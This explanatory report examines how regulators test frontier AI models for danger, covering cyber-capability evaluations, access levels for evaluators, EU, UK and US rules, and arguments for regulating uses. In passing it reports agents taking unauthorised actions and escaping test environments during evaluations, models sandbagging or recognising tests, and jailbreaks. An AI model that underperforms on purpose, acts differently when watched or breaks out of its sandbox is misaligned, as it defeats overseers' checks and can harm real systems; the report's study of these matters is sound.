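# Can regulators tell whether an AI model is dangerous? Tests, legal standards and the definition of harm

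## What it means to call an AI model dangerous

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer program that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A single general-purpose model can translate a contract, write software and explain a laboratory procedure. Some of its abilities would also help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Governments therefore want to know which models are dangerous, preferably before the public has them. There is no agreed test or legal standard for this, and no agreement on which harms should count.

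Three public bodies do much of the official testing and supervision of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for the US government. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government and publishes many of its results. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

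### How a model differs from a car or a drug

Developers do not design a model's abilities the way engineers design a car's brakes. They run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple computing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (the weights) whenever the network makes a mistake. A common training goal is to predict the next word. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such a goal captures only part of what developers want, and that some abilities are hard to predict even for someone who knows everything about the training set-up. Developers find out what a model can do by trying it after training.

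A general-purpose model also has no single purpose to test it against. A drug trial measures one compound, at a set dose, in patients with a particular condition. A car has to protect its passengers, so testers can drive it into a wall and check the dummies for damage. In *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), Jones, then a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, suggested that something like a crash test was possible for narrow AI, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, because its purpose is known. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know who will use it or for what.

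Safety engineers judge a product in the place where it will operate, as *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force around frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory the main precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. Engineers had trouble analysing an electric car motor apart from any particular vehicle, because it might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one real design. The problem is larger for a language model, which has vastly more possible uses than a motor.

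### A model that finds software flaws

On 7 April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be unusually good at computer security, both at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and at writing exploits (working programs that use those flaws). A later model in the same line, Mythos 5, is one of the two that the US government acted against in June 2026.

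*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its own model. The team put software and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run it and experiment. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy checked whether each report was real and important. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000.

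Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A month earlier, Anthropic had correctly written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but this would have been a poor guide to the next model's abilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This suggests that a developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping its ability to repair them. According to Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, a later OpenAI run that cost $1.2 million also produced both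 exploits and repairs, with 948 working ways to take full control of a Linux machine and a patch for every flaw involved.

### The model and what surrounds it

People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which combines the model with tools, instructions, filters and other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Deployment means putting a system into use, and it includes choosing who gets it. In Anthropic's tests, the system was Mythos Preview plus a coding tool and a sealed container. The first deployment was Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important software. If Anthropic had put the same model on a public website without filters, the danger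 would have been quite different, even though the model's weights would have been the same. If it had published the weights, making Mythos Preview an open-weight model, anyone could have built a system around it and nobody could have taken it back.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to make it do it, while its propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a coding model, makes a similar distinction between the tasks a model can complete and the behaviour it may show while completing them. Anthropic's results concern capability, since the testers told the model to look for flaws and write exploits. Whether the model would attack a network without being told to is a question of propensity and needs a different test.

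*PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models' propensity to use harmful tools in simulated tasks, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its safety score. This result comes from one scoring method applied to the models of 2025, but a correlation so close to zero gives regulators little reason to assume that more capable models behave better or worse.

How much a model's propensity to cause harm matters depends on whether the harmful intention comes from the model or its user. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that judging how likely a capability is to cause harm also requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. This is clearly right for a model that acts on its own. When a criminal directs the model, the intention is the criminal's, and much depends on safeguards such as training the model to refuse,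 filtering inputs and outputs, and restricting access. Trained refusal is itself a propensity, though one the developer has put there on purpose. Users can sometimes get past a safeguard, or "jailbreak" the model, by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Anthropic did not trust its existing safeguards in April, when it was unwilling to release its Mythos model publicly until it could control the most dangerous capabilities (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In October, Google similarly opened Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders first, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*.

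### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and risk is the probability of that harm combined with its size. For example, an unpatched flaw in a hospital's network is a hazard, and the harm it could cause is patients going untreated. The risk depends on how likely someone is to find and use the flaw, and on how much of the hospital would stop working.

A model that finds software flaws can lower or raise risk. It lowers risk when defenders use it to find and repair flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 of them in one release of Firefox, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But flaws are now found much faster than they are repaired. In April the maintainers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. By late May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more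 than ten thousand serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies checking, disclosure and patching as the new bottleneck. The unpatched flaws already existed, but anyone with a comparable model can now find them easily.

The evidence on actual attacks is fairly reassuring so far. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of exploited vulnerabilities stayed the same. However, the restricted release gave defenders a head start, and a general release might have gone differently. Attackers are also using AI. In November, Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized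 Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that Google's threat analysts have seen state-backed groups and criminals adopt it across their operations, including frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

Some people go further and treat the lack of disaster as evidence against the danger. According to the research group Epoch AI, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair reminder that a model can have a capability without causing harm, but it is much weaker evidence about risk, because a risk can be real in a year when nothing happens. A regulator would also need to know the marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

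### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that testers give to many models to compare their scores. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks that the team began testing whether it could find previously unknown flaws, which it could not do simply by remembering a solution.

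In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to make a model or system fail, changing their approach as they go. They may find a jailbreak that a fixed list of questions would miss. The results depend heavily on who is on the team and how much access they have, and a model may still have flaws even if the team finds none.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform tasks relevant to causing serious harm. To choose these tasks, testers need a threat model, so they must decide who the attacker is and what the attacker wants. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, makes this explicit.

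The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in. Performance was also still rising at the largest amount of computing the testers tried. Results like these depend on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out a model's full capability.

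An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not, on the same task. It comes closest to measuring what a model adds in practice, but it is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) illustrates the kind of effect such a study looks for. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. This is a striking anecdote, but it has only one participant and no comparison group.

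All these kinds of tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

### Four decisions behind one question

A regulator who asks whether a model is dangerous may be trying to decide whether a law covers it, whether the developer may release it or must withdraw it, or who pays for harm it contributed to. Evidence that is enough to decide one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

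To decide what a law covers, legislators need a trigger that a company can check in advance, such as a test score or the amount of computation used in training. The trigger can be fairly crude if the law requires little more than filing documents and reporting incidents, but it has to be much better if the law bans what it covers.

A decision about whether to release a model is a forecast, since nobody outside the company has used the model yet. A release can also be partial. Anthropic itself decided to release Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners but not to anyone else. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but participation is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government had still not published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House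 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By the time a regulator considers withdrawing a model, there may be real incidents to examine, and customers who have built products on the model will lose something if it goes. Mosk's findings, for example, would give a regulator little reason to withdraw Mythos Preview from firms that were using it to repair their software, even though there was good reason for caution before its release. Withdrawal is hardly an option for an open-weight model, because the files are already on other people's computers.

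Courts decide liability after the harm has happened, so they have to work out cause and fault rather than estimate a probability. Suppose an attacker uses a model to find a flaw that a software company has known about for months and not repaired, and then shuts down a hospital that has ignored its own security warnings. The attacker is plainly to blame, but the model's developer, the software company and the hospital may each have contributed. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with such cases, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice when much of the information about how a company manages its risks is not public.

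The four main views differ on what the law should examine. Supporters of testing before release want it to examine the model itself, since a dangerous one could do its damage or become impossible to withdraw before anyone had time to react. Others would regulate uses, because the same model can protect one network and break into another. A narrower proposal would cover only specified capabilities and the hazards they act on, such as dangerous pathogens and unpatched software, and leave most models alone. The fourth view places the duty on the developer, which decides how carefully to train, test and guard each model.

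## The case for testing models before release

Nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tries it, as the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview showed. Supporters of testing before release conclude that without such tests, the public would be the first to try the model and find out.

Developers do a good deal of testing anyway, but they also want to sell the model, and testing before release delays sales. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that long outside evaluations take up a company's staff and can interfere with its release schedule. A company that tests its own model also picks the tasks, decides how many times to run them and chooses which results to publish. Even honest staff can misjudge the results, because people with a launch date find it easier to accept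 a reassuring result than to look for mistakes in it.

There is little evidence on how often commercial pressure overrides safety concerns. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), but people who resign over safety are not a random sample of staff. Anthropic, however, kept Mythos Preview from the public in April although no law required it to. Supporters of mandatory testing can accept both facts, because they do not want the outcome to depend on which company reaches a dangerous capability first.

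The case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models. Suppose a test would delay a release by a month and might uncover a serious danger. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of uncovering the danger, multiplied by the harm the test would prevent, is larger than the loss from waiting. When a model runs on the company's own computers, the test prevents only the harm that would occur between release and the day the company notices the danger and switches the model off. The company can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so the test would prevent more harm, and the same chance of danger justifies a much longer delay.

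A national testing law has the least power over many of the releases that nobody can reverse. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from firms based in the United States and China, and that Chinese developers are publishing more open-weight models. A British law could stop a company in London from offering an open-weight model to customers, but it could not stop a developer in Hangzhou from putting the files online.

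### From a threat to a decision

In a December 2026 speech, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) covers the speech and the government's reply. The comparison fits the timing of the tests better than their content. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, so testers have to start with a particular harm and design tests for it.

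The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out these areas. Each area is far too broad to test, so testers begin with a threat scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and the means the attacker already has. For example, a small criminal group with ordinary computing skills might want to take over a hospital's network and demand a ransom.

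The testers then work out which capability the group is missing. It can already buy stolen passwords and rent servers, but it may have nobody who can get from one infected computer to control of the whole network, which takes a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. A model that can carry out the whole series would help this group a great deal, while one that writes better fraudulent emails would help it little. This part of the work depends more on people who know how criminals operate than on AI experts.

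Testers next need tasks that can stand in for the real attack. The UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network suits this scenario fairly well. To see the model's full capability, testers prefer a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, because they assume that a determined attacker would find a way around refusals. They also give it tools and plenty of computing power.

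Someone also has to set a threshold, preferably before seeing any results. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, which puts it over a threshold of one full takeover but apparently under a threshold of success in half of all attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure it is under the second threshold. Assuming the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at the 95% confidence level. More attempts would narrow that range, but they would not show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much risk people should have to bear. The Commons committee argued that the government should make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

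After measuring the capability, testers put the safeguards back and try to get the same help from the version that customers would use. A low failure rate can be misleading. If a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each has the same independent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from each refusal and companies can ban suspicious accounts, so the test needs people who persist and adapt as an attacker would. This step adds little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the files can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Whether such a model is dangerous therefore depends mostly on the capability result.

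Finally, the developer or a regulator decides whether to release the model, give it only to vetted users, require stronger safeguards or hold it back. A score below the threshold does not prove that a model is safe, partly because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The law has to assign the burden of proof for cases where the results are unclear.

The tests themselves can do damage. In July 2026 the UK AISI and two developers published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK AISI counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The case for testing still holds, since the same behaviour would have been worse in a released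 product. But testers need secure environments, and a law that applies only at release will miss some harm that happens earlier.

### What outside testers can see

Testers can miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or report a danger that does not exist or is smaller than they think (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators make more of both mistakes when they have little access to the model, little information about it and little time. They propose three levels of access, each covering both what evaluators can do with the model and what the company tells them.

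| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | Where the level might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also read some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial information | A model with a significant jump in capability |
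| AL3, "white-box" | Also read all internal signals and retrain the model | Comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Limited access to a model can produce false negatives. Suppose a model gives a correct answer to a dangerous question 5% of the time. A tester who asks ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing that answer, and needs about 60 attempts to bring the chance below 5%. Testers who have only the commercial product may run into limits on the number of requests, and its safeguards may hide the capability anyway. With grey-box access, a tester can often read the probability of a short answer directly instead of asking repeatedly. This helps much less with a 32-step attack, which has no single answer to look up.

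White-box access lets testers retrain the model briefly on related examples, which can bring out an ability it does not normally show. This also imitates what somebody could do with open weights. The model's written reasoning is useful at any level of access, because it can help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, wrote that the set-up of its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk (2026) cites this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* as a reason to give regulators more than the ability to send requests.

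False positives get less attention, but a company might lose months of sales because of one. A model may solve a test problem because the solution was in its training data, and a tester who knows nothing about that data will mistake recall for problem-solving ability. A tester who examines just the helpful-only version will learn what the model can do but will overstate the danger of the product customers get. Uuk therefore wants regulators to have both versions. With more time, evaluators can also repeat a surprising result and check whether a fault in their own software caused it.

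Evaluators have had especially little time to test models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least twenty business days.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and a leak would give attackers the same knowledge. Detailed probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of this with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file and rooms where visitors read documents on site. They are probably right about documents, but some of the more advanced technical protections are less ready.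 Secure enclaves, for example, let an evaluator work on a model without seeing its secrets, but everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. The three levels of access come from existing literature, expert discussions and the wording of the Code, so they are a reasonable guide to which access is better, but a regulator cannot use them to work out how many dangerous capabilities a black-box test will miss.

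### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers gave outside evaluators much more than a week of black-box access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

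OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator who works on site can look at internal test results, ask why the company dropped an experiment and follow a model through training, which should reduce false negatives. The conditions on publication are a weak point. A delay is harmless if the report concerns last year's practices, but a warning about a model that is about to come out loses most of its value to the public if it appears a month later. The effect of redaction is harder to judge because readers cannot see what is missing. The comparison with banks is also generous, since a bank examiner works for a public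 authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

The EU AI Office has asked for expert advice on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it wrote up in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

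### What the EU can demand

The EU has done more than the United States or Britain to make access to models a legal right. As Kodama and Chen explain, the AI Act's safety duties apply to every company that has used at least 10^25 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. According to European Commission guidance, such a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to bring in independent external evaluators, except for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate compliance in another way and may face more requests for information and access.

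These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Act is vague about what an evaluation involves. It mentions access through an API, a connection for sending requests to the model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft regulation of March 2026 was much more specific. According to Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, the draft gave the Commission access to the weights, the computers that host the model and everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission could also make a company switch off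 any logging that would let the company follow the evaluation. If the risk was serious, the Commission could order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

The European Commission adopted the regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August. The adopted rules cover the technical means by which companies must give access, the selection of independent experts, the conduct of proceedings and the protection of confidential information, according to a summary published with the Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The specific rights to weights and infrastructure described above come from the March draft, so anyone who wants to rely on one of them would need to check the final text.

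Uuk supported the draft's access powers but found several gaps. The draft set no minimum length for an evaluation and did not require the Commission to publish even a summary of the results. Its independence test for experts covered only the previous 12 months, while the European Medicines Agency restricts people who have worked for a drug company in the past three years. Uuk still proposed allowing people straight from AI companies to serve as evaluators until August 2028, because so few others can do the work. That concession is sensible, but it means recent industry employees could evaluate AI companies' models for two years.

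Since this summer the AI Office has also directly supervised some complete AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft procedure for these cases, on which the Commission consulted until 9 November. Supervising complete systems is useful because a test of the model alone leaves out the tools and filters around it.

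The Commission's power to act before a release is less certain. Stan reports that it can, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even a model a company never releases publicly may fall under the Act. This dispute matters because the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month. If the research exemption covers such tests, the EU's powers begin at about the time of release, and supporters of pre-release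 testing want checks completed by then.

Even on the broadest reading of the Act, the developer does the testing and the Commission may check it. Unlike a drug maker seeking a licence, the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

CAISI, the US testing body, has broad access to the leading American AI companies, but that access depends on their consent. It has signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after their public release.

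CAISI's role also changes with politics. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Itković kept testing models after that and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI. Its current director, Chris Fall, arrived after a predecessor had reportedly lost the job within four days. The institute has survived these changes, but a developer planning next year's release cannot be sure what the government will want from it.

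The UK AISI has a similar weakness and a longer public record. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get some developers' models for pre-release testing, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Cooperation has since improved. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told the Commons the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic with Mythos. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a month of testing to a few meetings.

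Continued access matters because test results go out of date quickly. In September, the AI minister told Parliament that, according to the UK AISI, the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were well above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year. If a company that cooperated last year refused access this year, the institute would have results only for a much weaker model.

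The Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It praised the UK AISI's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework. Four concern evidence: the state has no statutory power to obtain access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, developers need not produce evidence of safety before release, and they need not report incidents. Two concern the power to act: the government cannot properly restrict or halt deployment, and it has too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The other four are that Britain has not defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds, has weak controls on training, containment and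 companies' internal use of unreleased models, offers inadequate liability and redress, and gives whistleblowers too little protection.

A law that only gave the institute access to models would therefore do less than its supporters may hope. Even if the institute tested every model and found a serious danger, ministers would have no agreed threshold to compare it with and no clear power to stop the release.

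The government's position has shifted. In July 2025, in response to a question about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. In September 2026 Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. In December, the day after Metreweli's speech, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation to require independent testing. He argued that the developers of the most advanced models are mostly in the United States and China, and that if Britain acted alone it might lose access to their technology, including the technology it needs to defend itself. Business Quarter reports that the government would rather seek common international safeguards during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

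This objection is serious, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a company might well launch there late or not at all, but it is stronger against some laws than others. Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that they will accept outside testing in exchange for access to a large market. Once a company has prepared a model for European evaluators, giving the UK AISI the same access should take fairly little extra work. Companies would be much more likely to stay away if Britain required a separate test with its own threshold and timetable, or if ministers often used a power to block releases.

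Compulsion could also damage the institute's existing cooperation with companies. Companies that share information freely with a scientific partner may send a regulator only what their lawyers approve. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. The committee wants to add legal powers while protecting voluntary cooperation, which may be possible if the government uses the powers only when a company refuses to cooperate. But the institute will need companies' help even if it gains legal powers, because its £80 million a year is tiny compared with the more than £2 trillion that Metreweli estimated the world spends annually on AI.

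Many other governments are in Britain's position or a weaker one. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty "middle powers". These are jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. By 30 July 2026, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

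A body without powers can still warn the public or persuade a company to fix a problem, as long as it can get the model and publish the result. Most of these governments have much more control over the businesses, public bodies and online platforms that use a model than over the foreign company that trained it. Their prohibitions therefore address how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

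## The case for regulating uses rather than models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even a government that could regulate every developer should focus mainly on things other than the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they claim that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without first saying where and how people will use it. If they are right, testing a model on its own before release will tell a regulator little about most kinds of misuse.

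### What the model cannot see

The main example in this argument is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password or installing harmful software. Suppose the criminal asks a model to write an email telling an accounts clerk that an invoice is due today and that the details are attached. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal adds afterwards and never gives to the model. Real suppliers often send emails like this and might make exactly the same request, so the model can only write both emails or refuse both. To be sure of refusing every phishing request, it would have to stop writing emails.

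Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people, because models did so in their own small tests. A criminal can get such an email without bypassing a safeguard, and in that case a stronger safeguard would not help. A jailbreak is different because the developer can try to repair the safeguard that failed.

They find the same pattern in biology and disinformation. Information about making pathogens is already on the internet, they write, and a would-be bioterrorist has more trouble getting materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would have are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories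 for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context separately.

The biology example now holds up less well than the phishing one. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on open-weight models and biosecurity, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory protocols. A lack of this practical knowledge used to hold amateurs back. The essay also concedes that such scores had not yet translated cleanly into start-to-finish guidance for making a weapon. So models may now help more with the hard steps than Narayanan and Kapoor expected in 2024. Their point about the requests still holds, because a student and a terrorist whose cell cultures keep dying would ask much the same question.

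### When refusing everyone is worth it

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whoever asks for them and however they are used. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the subject consented. They still thought it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because users would lose little, whereas refusing to write emails at all would be absurd.

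This correction appears only in a footnote, but it is important because it means a model can sometimes prevent misuse without recognising it, by refusing good and bad requests alike. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm the refusals prevent and how much legitimate work they block. Working exploits for unpatched software are a harder case than email or nude images. A single exploit can do great damage and few people need one, but some of those who do are trying to protect hospitals from cyberattacks.

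A developer can reduce the loss by finding out who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that only verified users should get answers that could serve either good or bad purposes. Project Glasswing did something similar with organisations, giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Both approaches fit Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis, because the missing context comes from outside the model. But they also give the developer a large role in preventing misuse.

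### Defences where the attack lands

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model to watch for misuse and report it. An analyst who reviews hundreds of past requests from one account has much more evidence of what the user wanted than a model that must judge each request as it arrives, and that evidence may even include the resulting attack. Such monitoring does not help when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home.

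They would keep red-teaming but change its purpose. They think any model can be misused, so testers should instead find out what attackers will soon be able to do and warn the people who have to defend against it. They want outsiders to lead this work because companies have a reason not to look. A company that discovered its model was good at hacking, and could not prevent that use, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

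Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the rest of society usually bears the burden of these defences. They think developers have a moral duty to share it, but that the law has no tool to make them. The burden has since proved large in software security, where maintainers could not write patches as fast as Mythos Preview found flaws. Patching, a defence outside the model, was still the right response, but for a while it depended on the developer limiting access to the model to give maintainers more time.

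Narayanan and Kapoor have since built the argument into a broader view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both changed the world. According to a critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they advise governments to try to reduce their uncertainty about AI and make society resilient to catastrophes, and to avoid drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligent AI is on the way.

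In a post of May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor added that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The evidence from Mythos Preview is mixed. Its ability to write exploits improved suddenly, which supports the case for testing each new model. But Mosk found no increase in the number of exploited vulnerabilities, so the impact was not sudden, at least while access was limited.

### O'Keefe's reply

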